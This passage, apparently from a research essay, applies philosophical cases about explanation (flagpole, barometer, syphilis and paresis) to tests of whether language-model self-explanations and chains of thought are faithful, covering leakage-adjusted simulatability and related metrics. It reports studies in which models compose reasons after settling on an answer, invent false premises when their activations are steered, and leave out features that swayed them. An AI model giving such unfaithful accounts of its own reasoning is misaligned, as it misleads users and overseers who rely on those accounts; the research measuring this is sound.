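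A guest at a French country house complains that the shadow of a tower is about to reach the terrace. His host, the Chevalier, explains the shadow by the height of the tower. He says he had it built in 1930 and made it 175 feet high because Marie Antoinette would have been 175 that year. That night a housemaid tells the guest a different story. She says the tower marks the spot where the Chevalier killed a maid he had loved, and that it had to be so high because he had vowed that at every sunset its shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love.

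In this story, the Chevalier's vow explains the tower's height, though the shadow appears to. He made the vow before there was any tower, and the tower would be just as high if clouds had hidden every sunset since 1930. Van Fraassen comes close to conceding this when he describes the new relevant factor as "a person's desires", which he counts as another cause. Kitcher and Salmon objected to his theory, and Cani (2016) replies in *The Pragmatics of explanation* that they misunderstood the role of context in it. Whoever is right about the theory, no effect in the story explains its cause.

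It does suggest some care with explanations that mention a result. A model might write that it answered briefly "to keep the reply readable". The readable reply is an effect of that choice, but the aim of producing it, if the model had one, came first. The explanation is true only if something in the model, like the vow, came before the choice and led to it.

### Why new cases are not enough

Testing an explanation on related inputs stops an explainer from tailoring it to a single event. It doesn't restore the direction. Suppose someone believes that the pole is 12 m high because it casts a 14.3 m shadow at 40 degrees, and has to predict the shadow when the sun has climbed to 60 degrees:

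height = 14.3 × tan 40° = 12 m

new shadow = 12 / tan 60° = 6.9 m

The prediction is correct, and predictions for all other angles will be correct too. A predictor can calculate the height from the old shadow, and the height stays the same all day and determines every later shadow. On a test made up of sunny hours, this backward explanation could remove all of a predictor's errors, which would give the explanation an NSG of 1.

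The error in explaining the pole's height by its shadow shows only when something changes the usual relation between their lengths. If someone lengthens the shadow by shining a lamp on the pole, the explanation wrongly implies that the pole will grow.

### Explanations that cite the input

Van Fraassen notes that the shadow can at most explain "how we came to know" the height of the pole. This matters for language models because they can infer the height from the shadow, as a surveyor does. Given a shadow length of 14.3 m and a solar elevation of 40 degrees, a model outputs 12 m. We are then explaining the model's answer rather than the pole's height, and that answer does depend on the shadow. Likewise, chest pain is an effect of heart disease but can be a cause of a model's diagnosis.

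A prompt is complete before the model begins to answer, so the answer can't change it. An explanation that cites only features of the prompt may cite the wrong feature, but it can't cite an effect of the answer, so the flagpole problem mostly doesn't arise for explanations of this kind.

Exceptions can arise in a long conversation, because the model's earlier replies become part of its input. If a model first advises against an investment and is then asked why, it may cite the gloomy tone of the conversation, which its own advice produced. Other explanations only appear to cite the input. "The review sounds sarcastic" seems to describe the review, but the model may have found it sarcastic because it had already classified it as negative. Unlike a patient's age, which is stated in the prompt, sarcasm is partly the model's judgment, and the model can make that judgment after reaching its answer.

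### When the explanation gives away the answer

A post-hoc explanation comes after the answer and can simply repeat it. A reader who sees "I chose B because B is the best option" can infer that the model chose B, just as the surveyor can infer the flagpole's height from its shadow.

In 2020 this was a serious difficulty. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, wanted to run simulatability tests on explanations in ordinary language, and their predictor had to guess the very answer that the explanation was about. They used T5, a language model from Google, on two tasks: multiple-choice questions about common sense, and pairs of sentences where the model had to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Another T5 model served as the predictor. During its training they randomly withheld the question or the explanation, so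 that it could later work from either one alone. Their measure, *leakage-adjusted simulatability* (LAS), takes five steps:

1. The predictor guesses the model's answer from the question alone.
2. It guesses again from the question and the explanation.
3. It guesses once more from the explanation alone. If this guess is right, the explanation counts as *leaking*.
4. The researchers separate leaking from non-leaking explanations, and work out for each group how much accuracy rose between steps 1 and 2.
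5. They average the two results, with equal weight for each group:

LAS = ½ × (gain among leaking explanations + gain among non-leaking explanations)

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak. Among those 80, correct predictions rise from 56 to 76, a gain of 25 percentage points. Among the other 20, they fall from 12 to 10, a loss of 10 points. The overall gain is 18 points, but LAS weights the two groups equally, giving (25 − 10) / 2 = 7.5. This keeps the leaking explanations from dominating the score just because there are more of them.

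Hase and colleagues estimated that about 85 percent of explanations written by people gave away the answer on the commonsense questions, and about 97 percent did on the sentence pairs. They did not think this made the explanations bad. For example, one question asked what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, and a model explained that "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". That gives away the answer, "exhaustion", but also offers a reason for it.

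The table shows the main results. Accuracy is the predictor's accuracy with both question and explanation.

| How the explanation came about | Accuracy, sentence pairs (%) | LAS, sentence pairs | LAS, common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 98.4 | 4.3 | 14.7 |
| The model wrote it from its finished answer | 99.97 | 4.3 | −1.3 |
| The same kind of model wrote it without seeing the answer | 93.7 | −15.8 | −7.1 |
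| A model wrote it first, and a second model answered with it in view | 93.9 | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| A model wrote one for every option, and a second model then chose | 99.8 | 6.7 | 10.3 |

The second row shows why the adjustment was needed. The predictor was almost never wrong, yet the adjusted score was only 4.3, with a margin of error of 4.1.

The comparison between the second and third rows is more troubling. The explanation did not influence the answer in either case, but explanations that the model derived from its answer scored about 20 points higher on the sentence pairs than explanations it wrote independently. On the commonsense questions the difference was about 6 points, and the margins of error overlap. Explanations derived from the answer therefore still scored higher after the correction for leakage. The method in the last row scored best of all the models, but there the reasons came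 before the choice.

People seem to like explanations that leak the answer. When Hase and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate the explanations, leakage was the best predictor of a high rating. The automatic check also missed some leaks. When the researchers took the predictor's place on 600 examples, they found leaks in 87 of the 214 explanations that the T5 predictor had labeled non-leaking.

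Some leaks would escape the check. Suppose a question mentions Rome, Paris and Oslo, and the explanation is "It's the last city mentioned." The explanation doesn't reveal the answer without the question, so it counts as non-leaking. Anyone who also has the question knows that the answer is Oslo, and this improvement in prediction would raise the explanation's LAS score.

Chen and colleagues, and later Mayne and colleagues, dealt with leakage more directly by asking the predictor about a different input. In Mayne and colleagues' version, the predictor already knows the first answer, so an explanation that only repeats it should score about zero. This removes the crudest form of the problem, but an explanation can still predict new answers by citing an effect that reveals the cause, just as the length of a flagpole's shadow with the sun at 40 degrees can be used to predict its length with the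 sun at 60.

### Reasoning that follows the answer

A model writes its chain of thought before its answer, but it may have computed the answer before writing the first step. When Kang and colleagues altered the written sum in their addition experiments, the model often still gave its original answer, so the text can't have been the answer's only source.

A model might always pick the first option in a list and then compose reasons for it. Asked which of Oslo, Rome and Paris would suit a summer holiday, it settles on Oslo and, before stating its answer, writes that the traveler dislikes heat. The question does mention the dislike of heat, but the weight the model gives it is an effect of choosing Oslo. If a researcher changes the traveler's budget but keeps the cities in the same order, a reader who trusts the reasoning will correctly predict Oslo again. The prediction would fail if the researcher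 moved Rome to the top of the list, but the usual procedure doesn't guarantee that anyone will try this.

Whether such reasoning is an effect depends on what it is supposed to explain. If it is supposed to explain why the model chose Oslo, it is an effect, like the flagpole's shadow, because the model composed it after choosing. If it is supposed to explain why the model printed "Oslo", the reasoning and the printed word are both effects of the earlier choice.

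In many of Kang and colleagues' trials, though, the output did change to match the edit. An explanation that cites a reasoning step may therefore be citing either a cause or an effect, and a reader usually can't tell which from the text.

### Features the model does not use

The same thing can happen among the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer. Researchers often train a small program, called a *probe*, to read some property of the input or the answer from these numbers. An accurate probe shows that the information is there, but the model may make no use of it. A toy program for diagnosing heart disease shows how:

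- decision = "yes" if the patient is over 60, otherwise "no"
- note = a copy of the decision
- output = the decision

An observer who can read the note will predict the output correctly for every patient. But the explanation "The output was yes because the note was yes" is still false, because nothing in the program reads the note, so changing it from "yes" to "no" would not affect the output.

A flagpole keeps its height from hour to hour, so one shadow is enough to predict the rest. The program, however, writes a new note for each patient, so an observer who sees only the second patient's profile learns little from hearing about the first patient's note, unless the explanation also describes how notes depend on profiles. In tests like Mayne and colleagues', where the predictor never sees the model's internal state, an explanation that only cites the note would probably score badly.

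An explanation that cites an effect is more likely to pass a predictive test when the effect is an internal state with an everyday name. Suppose a model explains its diagnosis by writing that it judged the patient to be at high risk. A reader can estimate from the second profile whether the model would judge that patient to be at high risk too, and predict its answer accordingly. The prediction will be equally good whether the model based the diagnosis on the risk or inferred the risk from the diagnosis. To find out which, a researcher would have to change the judgment inside the model, for example by activation patching, and see whether the diagnosis changes too.

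## Can an explanation predict well by citing a mere correlate? The barometer and the storm

Suppose that a storm always follows a sharp fall in a working barometer. Anyone who sees the barometer fall sharply can then deduce the storm from that fall and this law, so on the DN model the reading explains the storm. Salmon counts this among the standard counterexamples to the model, because a drop in air pressure causes both the reading and the storm, and neither effect explains the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) traces the example to a 1969 paper by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey.

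A flagpole's shadow can't explain the pole's height because it is an effect of that height. The barometer reading comes before the storm and isn't an effect of it, so a rule that explanations may cite only earlier facts wouldn't exclude it. Salmon describes a case that looks similar, in which sailors long before Newton knew that the tides correlate with the moon's position and phase but knew of no causal connection. The moon does cause the tides, while a barometer doesn't cause storms, but a sailor could have the same record of correct predictions using either.

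### Screening off

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described the statistics of common causes in *The Direction of Time*, which came out in 1956, after his death. A factor C *screens off* A from E if, once we know C, learning A doesn't change the probability of E:

P(E, given A and C) = P(E, given C)

Suppose someone keeps a weather diary for 1,000 days, and the pressure drops on 200 of them. When it drops, the barometer falls 90 percent of the time and a storm follows 80 percent of the time. On the other 800 days, the barometer falls 5 percent of the time, through some fault, and a storm follows 10 percent of the time. If the pressure is the only link between the two, the diary should look like this:

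| Kind of day | Days | Storms | Share with a storm (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barometer fell | 220 | 148 | 67 |
| Barometer did not fall | 780 | 92 | 12 |
| Pressure dropped, barometer fell | 180 | 144 | 80 |
| Pressure dropped, barometer did not fall | 20 | 16 | 80 |
| Pressure steady, barometer fell | 40 | 4 | 10 |
| Pressure steady, barometer did not fall | 760 | 76 | 10 |

The first two rows show that the barometer helps predict the weather. The other four show that it adds nothing for someone who already knows the pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) makes the same point with a broken barometer. If the pressure drops but a fault keeps the mercury from moving, a storm is just as likely as if the instrument worked.

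Screening off doesn't prove that there is a common cause, though, because the middle link of a chain also screens off the two ends from each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of unprotected sex, which can lead to HIV infection, which in turn can lead to AIDS. Among people with HIV, those who caught it through sex should be no more likely to develop AIDS than those who caught it some other way. Now imagine a world where barometers control the weather, so that a falling barometer lowers the pressure and the low pressure brings a storm. The two possibilities are:

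- Common cause: barometer ← pressure → storm
- Chain: barometer → pressure → storm

Both worlds can produce exactly the figures in the table. We can't work out from the diary which one we live in, however long it is, unless it records whether the pressure or the barometer moved first. The two worlds differ when someone forces the mercury down on randomly chosen days. If the pressure is a common cause, storms will follow on 24 percent of those days, the same as on any other day. If barometers control the weather, storms will follow on 67 percent of them.

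Salmon once hoped to define explanation by statistics alone. In 1971 he proposed that an explanation should list the factors that change the probability of the outcome. This handles the barometer quite well, since the reading makes no further difference once the pressure is listed. But such a list doesn't distinguish a common cause from a causal chain, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Salmon later gave up the attempt.

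In 1988 the computer scientist Judea Pearl proved that correlations identify the causal structure if causes always come before their effects, every combination of the variables' values has some chance of occurring, and no common cause is missing from the data. The proof also makes two assumptions about how causes affect probabilities. When an explanation cites features of the prompt, the first condition holds because the prompt comes before the model's answer, but some combinations of features may hardly ever occur. With a chain of thought, the more likely problem is a missing common cause, because the computation that produces the text may also produce the answer.

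### Education and occupation

Suppose a simple model predicts that a person earns over $50,000 if, and only if, the person has a degree. It says yes for a woman who has a degree and a professional job, and explains that she has a professional job. Since a degree helps people get such jobs, education influences both the occupation on her record and the model's answer:

occupation ← education → answer

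Occupation, like the barometer, is a mere correlate. Researchers test the explanation on 100 related records. A predictor who trusts it expects the model to output yes for every professional and no for everyone else. Records with the same education and occupation as hers differ in some other way, such as age.

| What changes | Records | Model's answer | Prediction | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
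| Neither | 45 | Yes | Yes | 45 |
| Both | 45 | No | No | 45 |
| Occupation only | 5 | Yes | No | 0 |
| Education only | 5 | No | Yes | 0 |

The predictor is right 90 percent of the time, although the explanation is false. Someone without an explanation who always predicted that the first answer would stay the same would be right on the 50 records where education doesn't change, or 50 percent of the time. The false explanation therefore has an NSG of (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80, more than twice the best model's score in Mayne and colleagues' study.

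The predictor is wrong on all ten records where the person has a degree or a professional job but not both. These records show that education screens off occupation from the answer, since all 50 people with a degree get a yes, including the five without a professional job. An average over all 100 records gives these ten little weight.

We can work out how much the false explanation gains from the correlation. Let d be the share of records on which exactly one of the two features changes, and let education still change on half of all records, so that accuracy without the explanation stays at 0.50. Then:

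accuracy with the false explanation = 1 − d

NSG = (1 − d − 0.50) / 0.50 = 1 − 2d

The true explanation scores 1 at every value of d. If the two features always change together, d is 0 and the false explanation also scores 1. At d = 0.25 it scores 0.50. If each feature changes on half the records, independently of the other, d is 0.50 and the false explanation scores 0.

### Choosing the related inputs

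How well a false explanation scores therefore depends on which related inputs the researchers choose. Mayne and colleagues describe three mistakes researchers could make. They could change too little, as earlier tests did by altering one concept at a time, and so miss how features work together. They could make irrelevant or incoherent changes, for example by inserting random words or letting a language model edit the question freely. Or they could move so far from the original question that the predictor needs to know what the model believes about the world, as with the pea and the dollar bill.

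They look for real records that differ from the original in at most two features. To find them, they first sort quantities such as age into a few broad bands and remove duplicates. They then build a set of neighbors for each original, alternating between records with the same true outcome and records with the other outcome. They leave out an original if it has fewer than ten such neighbors or if the outcomes are too unbalanced.

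Changing one feature at a time is the best way to separate education from occupation. If only the occupation changes and the answer stays the same, that is evidence against an explanation that cites occupation alone. But this method can also mislead. Suppose a model outputs yes for anyone who has a degree or a professional job. For a professional with a degree, changing either feature alone leaves the answer at yes, so it looks as if neither matters. The answer becomes no only when both change.

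A two-feature change can reveal that kind of rule, but it can't show which feature was responsible. A model that used only education or only occupation would also switch to no when both changed. Mayne and colleagues report a real case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained its prediction of a person's income without mentioning race or marital status, then changed its prediction for a record on which both were different. The explanation left something out, but this comparison doesn't show whether it was race, marital status or the combination. Researchers need both one-feature and two-feature changes, and a limit of two allows for both.

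The limit also tends to separate features that usually go together. In the income records, if occupation changes and at most one of the other ten features may change with it, education stays the same unless it is that one. A test built this way would probably contain more informative cases than the 10 in 100 of the example. The procedure doesn't guarantee this, because it balances outcomes and not combinations of features. Some combinations also never occur in real data, such as an age in the thirties with menopause at 40 or later. If the original patient is in her sixties and has that menopausal status, any real record of a woman in her thirties must differ in menopausal status as well as age. Between those two patients, an explanation that cites menopause predicts as well as one that cites age.

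Education and occupation seem to cause trouble in the actual income test. Mayne and colleagues compared how often an explanation misled all five predictors when a given feature had changed and when it had not. Their chart shows that explanations did so 1.60 times as often when education had changed, though their text says about 1.4. For occupation, the two figures are 1.29 and about 1.25. Race, sex and age made almost no difference. Mayne and colleagues think models have trouble putting their reasoning about the most relevant features into words. Explanations that credited education with occupation's influence, or the reverse, could produce the same pattern, and these ratios can't distinguish the two possibilities.

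Researchers can break any correlation by editing the input, but the edited input may make no sense. The earlier method that produced the impossible menopause record for Mayne and colleagues also promoted an employee to an executive position and left his salary below $3,000 a month. In one of the moral dilemmas, it produced a scenario in which a car kills the people on the pedestrian crossing by crashing into a barrier. If a model changes its answer in such a case, it may be reacting to the oddity, so the change is weak evidence of how the model uses the edited feature elsewhere.

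For a set of questions about social stereotypes, Mayne and colleagues edited more carefully, having a language model make the edits and telling it to keep them possible. On 2,013 pairs of questions, the NSG was 9.4 percent for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9 percent for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35 percent for each in the main study. The edits may have removed correlations that had helped the predictors. The change of subject could also explain the lower scores, since scores on the moral dilemmas, which also touch on social bias, were similarly low without this editing.

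Which kind of input is better depends on what the researchers want to know. If they want to predict a model's answers about next month's applicants, they should test on realistic ones, because the same correlations will still hold. To find out whether the model said yes *because of* a person's occupation, they need cases where occupation and education don't follow the usual correlation. Many of these cases are realistic too, since plenty of people have a professional job and no degree. Researchers can look for such records and report the accuracy on them separately. With 1,000 pairs per dataset, even a 10 percent share would provide 100 of them.

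### When reasoning and answer share a cause

Education and occupation both appear in the prompt, so researchers can vary one without the other. The computation behind an answer, however, is hidden, and it may cause both the chain of thought and the answer. If it does, readers can predict the answer from the chain of thought as well as they could if the answer depended on that text.

Researchers had already applied Reichenbach's idea to older kinds of explanation. In *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2023) studied 30,000 small image classifiers and the maps meant to explain their outputs by marking the most important pixels. The settings that engineers choose before training affect both the output and the map. If a map explains the output, it should depend on these settings mainly through the output. With some mapping methods, however,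 the settings influenced the map much more than the output. The output also had less influence on the map in the most accurate classifiers than in less accurate ones.

In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) tried to tell the two structures apart in language models by changing either the reasoning or the question. In one experiment they kept the question and replaced the model's reasoning with randomized reasoning. Accuracy should fall if the answer depends on the reasoning. In another they kept the reasoning and added a remark to the question in which the user suggests a wrong answer. This should make no difference if the reasoning alone determines the answer. They called the structure a chain if only the change in reasoning had a statistically significant effect, and a common cause if only the remark did. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of their tasks.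 ProofWriter and FOLIO are sets of logic problems.

| Model and task | Normal | Randomized reasoning | Misleading remark | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, nine-digit addition | 99.8 | 99.4 | 82.6 | Common cause |
| GPT-4, three-digit multiplication | 81.6 | 4.0 | 84.8 | Chain |
| GPT-4, ProofWriter | 70.8 | 62.6 | 70.3 | Chain |
| GPT-4, FOLIO | 68.6 | 63.7 | 67.1 | Neither had an effect |
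| DeepSeek-R1, nine-digit addition | 99.6 | 27.8 | 97.8 | Both had an effect |

When GPT-4 adds, its written steps are like the barometer. They almost always agree with the answer, but replacing them hardly changes the answer. When it multiplies, its accuracy falls sharply without the steps. The same model's written steps can therefore affect its answers much more on one task than on another that looks similar to a reader.

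Fu and colleagues tested five ordinary language models and five reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length before answering, on six tasks each. They found a chain in 30 percent of cases for the ordinary models and 63 percent for the reasoning models, and a common cause in 20 percent and 3 percent. In another 27 percent and 3 percent, neither change had a significant effect. These cases also resemble the barometer, because the question seems to lead to the answer without help from the text. In total, the written reasoning had no significant effect in 47 percent of cases for the ordinary models and about 6 percent for the reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which had learned by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, each showed a chain on five of the six tasks.

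DeepSeek-R1 also provides an example of screening off within a chain. It generates a long stretch of thinking, then a shorter written solution, then its final answer. On multiplication, randomizing the thinking while keeping the solution lowered accuracy only from 99.0 to 98.8 percent. Randomizing the solution lowered it to 65.2 percent. We should expect this if the thinking affects the answer through the solution, because keeping the solution fixed then blocks the thinking's influence.

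The labels overstate how certain the verdicts are. Randomizing the reasoning lowered GPT-4's score by 8 points on ProofWriter and 5 on FOLIO, but only the ProofWriter drop was significant. ProofWriter had 600 problems and FOLIO only 204, so sample size may partly explain the different verdicts. More fundamentally, a model may use its written reasoning when that reasoning makes sense and switch to another method when it doesn't. GPT-4's results on addition show that it can do without the written steps, but not that it ignores them when they are correct.

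*Post-hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* approaches the problem from the other end, by changing the hidden computation.

This 2026 paper reports that a simple probe can read a model's final answer from its internal activity before the model has written any reasoning. To build the probe, the researchers averaged the activity that preceded each of two answers and took the difference between the two averages. When they pushed the model's activity in the direction of that difference, the model changed its answer. When they pushed it toward a wrong answer, it sometimes invented false premises that supported the answer, sometimes wrote premises from which the answer didn't follow, and often did both.

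Changing the hidden activity would also alter the answer if the activity shaped the text and the text shaped the answer, since the change could pass through the text. The cases where the answer doesn't follow from the text are better evidence of a common cause, because the written premises can hardly account for the answer. The paper also suggests that the probe detects ideas relevant to the question that are enough to settle the answer, and not a separate record of the answer. Replacing the text, as Fu and colleagues did, shows whether the answer needs the text, while changing the hidden activity shows whether something earlier can determine both the text and the answer.

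Like a post-hoc explanation, a chain of thought that has no influence on the answer can still describe the hidden computation correctly, much as a working barometer indicates the air pressure. The invented premises show that it can also be wrong, at least when researchers have interfered with the computation.

Tests that only change the question can't show whether the written reasoning produced the answer. Each new question starts a new hidden computation, which can again produce both the text and a matching answer, so a reader who wrongly believes that the written steps led to the answer will keep predicting well. In terms of the income example, d stays close to 0. The barometer problem is worse when a test leaves stronger correlations intact. Researchers can weaken those correlations for features of the prompt by choosing better related inputs, but for written reasoning they have to change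 the text or the computation behind it.

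## Can a true explanation fail to help prediction? Syphilis and paresis

Paresis is a late form of syphilis that attacks the brain. Only people with untreated syphilis develop it, so a doctor can explain a patient's paresis by the earlier infection. But most people with untreated syphilis never get paresis, so someone who knows only of the infection must predict that paresis will not occur, as Michael Scriven pointed out in 1959 in a passage that Hempel quotes. The infection therefore explains the paresis, even though knowing about the infection alone would not have led anyone to expect it.

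Syphilis seems to explain paresis without predicting it, so this case tests whether predictive adequacy is necessary for an explanation to be true. It differs from the barometer case, where the reading predicts the storm but doesn't explain it.

The sources disagree about how rare paresis is. Hempel says "quite a small percentage" of patients develop it, while Salmon puts the figure at about 25 percent of those with latent untreated syphilis and gives no source. The argument works with either figure, because "no paresis" is the best prediction for each patient as long as fewer than half develop it. At 25 percent, a doctor who predicts "no paresis" for 100 untreated patients is right about 75 times.

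Salmon also notes that the case counts only against the version of the symmetry thesis that includes statistical explanations. That version is the closer parallel to tests of language models.

### Incomplete, or merely improbable?

Hempel replied that syphilis alone doesn't adequately explain paresis. It is a necessary condition, and necessary conditions don't in general explain the outcome. Otherwise we could explain why a man won first prize in the Irish sweepstakes by pointing out that he had bought a ticket. Hempel gave a similar answer to a critic named Barker, who described a patient dying of pneumonia, a disease that people usually survive. Hempel wrote that the bare fact of pneumonia doesn't explain the death. A very severe case in a weak or elderly patient might explain it, but anyone who knew those facts could also have predicted the death with the same probability.

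In his 1962 essay *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, Hempel suggests how to understand the doctor's claim. A dropped cigarette sets a haystack on fire only under further conditions, which nobody can fully list. To say that the cigarette caused the fire is to say that some such conditions held, and that under them a dropped cigarette always starts a fire. Hempel compares this to a note saying that treasure is hidden somewhere, which becomes more useful as someone narrows down the location. Read this way, the doctor's claim implies that something distinguishes the patients who develop paresis from those who don't, and that doctors will be able to predict paresis once researchers find it.

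Salmon dropped the demand for high probability. He argued that whether a factor helps explain an outcome depends on whether it changes the outcome's probability. Almost everyone who takes vitamin C for a cold recovers within a week, but so does almost everyone with a cold who doesn't take it, so the vitamin doesn't explain the recovery. Untreated syphilis makes paresis considerably more likely than in the general population, so it helps explain paresis.

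Salmon (1978), in *Why Ask, "Why?"?*, gives a more extreme case. Some of the soldiers who watched an American atomic bomb test at close range in 1957 later developed leukemia. Their chance of getting it was much less than 1 in 100, but markedly higher than other people's. Physicists and doctors know roughly how the radiation reached the soldiers' cells and made them susceptible. Salmon thinks some of the interactions between the radiation and the cells may be random by nature. If they are, no hidden condition would complete the explanation, and Hempel's promise can't be kept.

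The sweepstakes example is awkward for Salmon because nobody can win without a ticket, so on his account the ticket helps explain the win. Whether this is absurd depends on whom we compare the winner with. The ticket explains why he won and his brother, who never enters, didn't, but not why he won and the other ticket holders didn't. Similarly, syphilis explains why this patient has paresis and an uninfected neighbor doesn't, but not why another patient with untreated syphilis escaped it.

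Hempel's reply protects his thesis by setting a stricter standard for what counts as an explanation. It does little to support the necessity claim, which is meant to cover any true explanation, including a partial one. Self-explanations are nearly always partial. A model that writes "I chose B because of the hint" may be right even though it hasn't listed every condition under which hints affect its answers.

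### A hint that usually fails

Suppose a model answers similar questions, each with two options, A and B. It chooses B 2 percent of the time without a hint, and 20 percent of the time when the question includes a sentence suggesting B. If the hint never turns a B into an A, then out of 100 answers with the hint, 2 would have been B anyway and 18 are B because of the hint. If the model attributed all 20 to the hint, 18 of its explanations would be true.

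Now a predictor reads one of these true explanations and has to predict the model's answer to another question from the set, again with the hint. Before reading the explanation, it put the first B down to chance and gave B a probability of 2 percent. Suppose the explanation leads it to the correct figure, 20 percent. Its best guess is A both times, and it is right 80 percent of the time both times:

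NSG = (0.80 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0

The predictor has learned something true about the model, but its accuracy hasn't changed. With two options, accuracy changes only if the explanation moves the predictor's probability for an option across one half.

A predictor's *logarithmic score* on a question is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer that the model then chose. A predictor that was certain and right scores 0, and all other scores are negative. The unit is the nat.

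| Predictor's probability for B | Score when the model answers A (80% of cases) | Score when the model answers B (20% of cases) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, without the explanation | ln 0.98 = −0.02 | ln 0.02 = −3.91 | −0.80 |
| 20%, with the explanation | ln 0.80 = −0.22 | ln 0.20 = −1.61 | −0.50 |

The explanation improves the average score by about 0.30 nats per case. The predictor does slightly worse when the model answers A and much better when it answers B. So the paresis case doesn't refute the necessity claim if "predict better" means having better probabilities.

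This way of scoring fits Salmon's view well, because a predictor gets its best average score when its probabilities match the actual rates. Salmon writes that in his theory "high probability per se has no particular virtue", and that what matters is getting the objective probabilities right.

However, a true explanation can make predictions worse if it leaves out how much the cause matters. "Because of the hint" leaves out how strong the hint's influence is. A reader who takes the hint to be decisive will predict B every time and be right only 20 percent of the time, which gives an NSG of −3. The average logarithmic score also falls, to −1.86, if the predictor gives B a probability of 90 percent. In this example, the explanation improves the logarithmic score only if the predictor gives B a probability between 2 and about 58 percent.

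Researchers can also keep accuracy as the measure but remove the hint. Although having syphilis is a poor reason to predict paresis, not having it is an excellent reason to predict that someone won't get paresis. Suppose a predictor is told that the model answered B with the hint, and has to predict its answer to the same question without it. A predictor that expects the same answer will guess B and be right 2 percent of the time. One that relies on the explanation will guess A and be right 98 percent of the time. The hint has a low probability of producing B, but the explanation is very useful here because B hardly ever occurs without the hint.

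### Scoring rare influences

Hase and Potts use this design. Their predictor takes a question with a hint, the model's chain of thought and its answer, then predicts what the model would answer without the hint. The training hints changed the model's answer on 35 percent of questions, and the test hints on 16 percent. A predictor that always predicts no change would therefore be right 65 percent of the time on the training hints and 84 percent on the test hints, without using the chain of thought.

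To avoid rewarding this, Hase and Potts use the geometric mean of two rates:

G-mean = √(hit rate × specificity)

The hit rate is the share of influenced answers that the predictor identifies as influenced. Specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it identifies as uninfluenced. A predictor that never predicts a change has a specificity of 1 but a hit rate of 0, so its G-mean is 0. One that always predicts a change also has a G-mean of 0. An ordinary average of the two rates would be 0.5 for both predictors.

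Suppose a predictor reads the chains of thought and has a hit rate of 75 percent and a specificity of 85 percent with both sets of hints.

| | Hints change 35% of answers | Hints change 16% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if the predictor never expects a change (%) | 65.0 | 84.0 |
| Accuracy after reading the chains of thought (%) | 81.5 | 83.4 |
| NSG | 0.47 | −0.04 |
| G-mean after reading | 0.80 | 0.80 |

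The chains of thought are equally informative in both columns, and the G-mean is the same. The columns differ only in how often the hint has an influence, but judged by accuracy, the chains of thought look valuable in the first column and slightly harmful in the second.

It doesn't solve the whole problem, though, because the predictor still has to answer yes or no. If every chain of thought correctly gave the hint a one-in-five chance of changing the answer, a predictor that always chose the more likely outcome would never predict a change, and the G-mean would be 0. A logarithmic score could still reward the explanation.

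The 35 percent figure also measures something different from the 20 percent in the weak-hint example. Hase and Potts mostly had the model choose the likeliest next piece of text at every step, which leaves little to chance. So the 35 percent is roughly the share of questions on which the hints work, not the chance that a hint works on a given run. Something presumably distinguishes those questions, perhaps that the model was less confident of the answer. Hempel had this kind of situation in mind, where a fuller explanation would include that difference and allow a confident prediction. When a model's output is partly random, its answers are more like Salmon's leukemia cases.

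### Random answers

Randomness in a model's answers limits how much any explanation can help prediction, with or without a hint. Mayne and colleagues measured this limit for two of their reference models by having each answer all the related questions many times. A predictor that always guessed the model's most frequent answer to each question would reach an NSG of 77.8 percent for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0 percent for Gemma 3 27B. Given the main study's baselines, these ceilings correspond to accuracies of about 94 and 97 percent.

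The measured scores were 35.6 and 34.9 percent, far below the ceilings, so Mayne and colleagues conclude that randomness doesn't account for most of the shortfall. But randomness does affect comparisons between models. The two scores were almost equal, but dividing each by its ceiling shows that explanations removed about 46 percent of the avoidable errors for Qwen and 38 percent for Gemma.

In the extreme case, a model chooses A and B equally often. Any guess is right half the time, so even a perfect explanation can't raise accuracy. It could still improve a logarithmic score. If a predictor gives A a 90 percent probability and then learns from the explanation that the model was equally likely to choose either, it can change this to 50 percent, which raises its average score from −1.20 to −0.69. Mayne and colleagues agree that a perfectly faithful explanation would include such uncertainty,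 but they never saw an explanation that did.

### What the predictor already knows

Salmon's 1978 lecture begins with Laplace's demon, an imaginary intelligence that knows all the laws of nature and the exact state of the universe at one moment, and can calculate everything else from them. Salmon asks whether the demon would have anything left to learn. If it took part in a simulatability test, it would predict every answer correctly without an explanation, so even a true explanation couldn't improve its accuracy. The formula for NSG would give 0 / 0.

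A true explanation also does little to help ordinary predictors when they had already assumed what it states. Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease and gives the patient's chest pain as its reason. A predictor with some medical knowledge probably expected the model to use chest pain, so the explanation, though true, adds little to its predictions.

Mayne and colleagues show how much the baseline affects the measured gain in prediction. In an extra test on the Qwen models, they measured the baseline with both the model's first answer and its explanation hidden from the predictor. Qwen 3 0.6B, which scored lowest in the main study, now had the largest gain in its family. It gives nearly the same answer to every question in a dataset, a pattern that predictors miss at first but can learn from one example. Much of the new gain therefore comes from seeing the first answer, and the model's explanations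 were no more truthful than before.

### Explanations that the predictor can't use

A true explanation can also be too long, too technical or too incomplete to help its reader predict what the model will do. Suppose a model truthfully writes that it flags a payment when its estimate of the fraud risk passes 0.7. This describes the model's rule exactly, but it barely helps a predictor that can't work out the estimate for the next payment. The tools for reading a model's internal activity had a similar weakness, since they named a feature and a behavior but hardly ever the link between them.

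The Qwen models' chains of thought helped predictors less than their explanations for users did. Mayne and colleagues suggest that predictors may have had trouble finding the relevant parts of the chains of thought, which were much longer. They also point out that the models were explicitly asked to name the important features only when writing the explanations for users.

### One explanation, five readers

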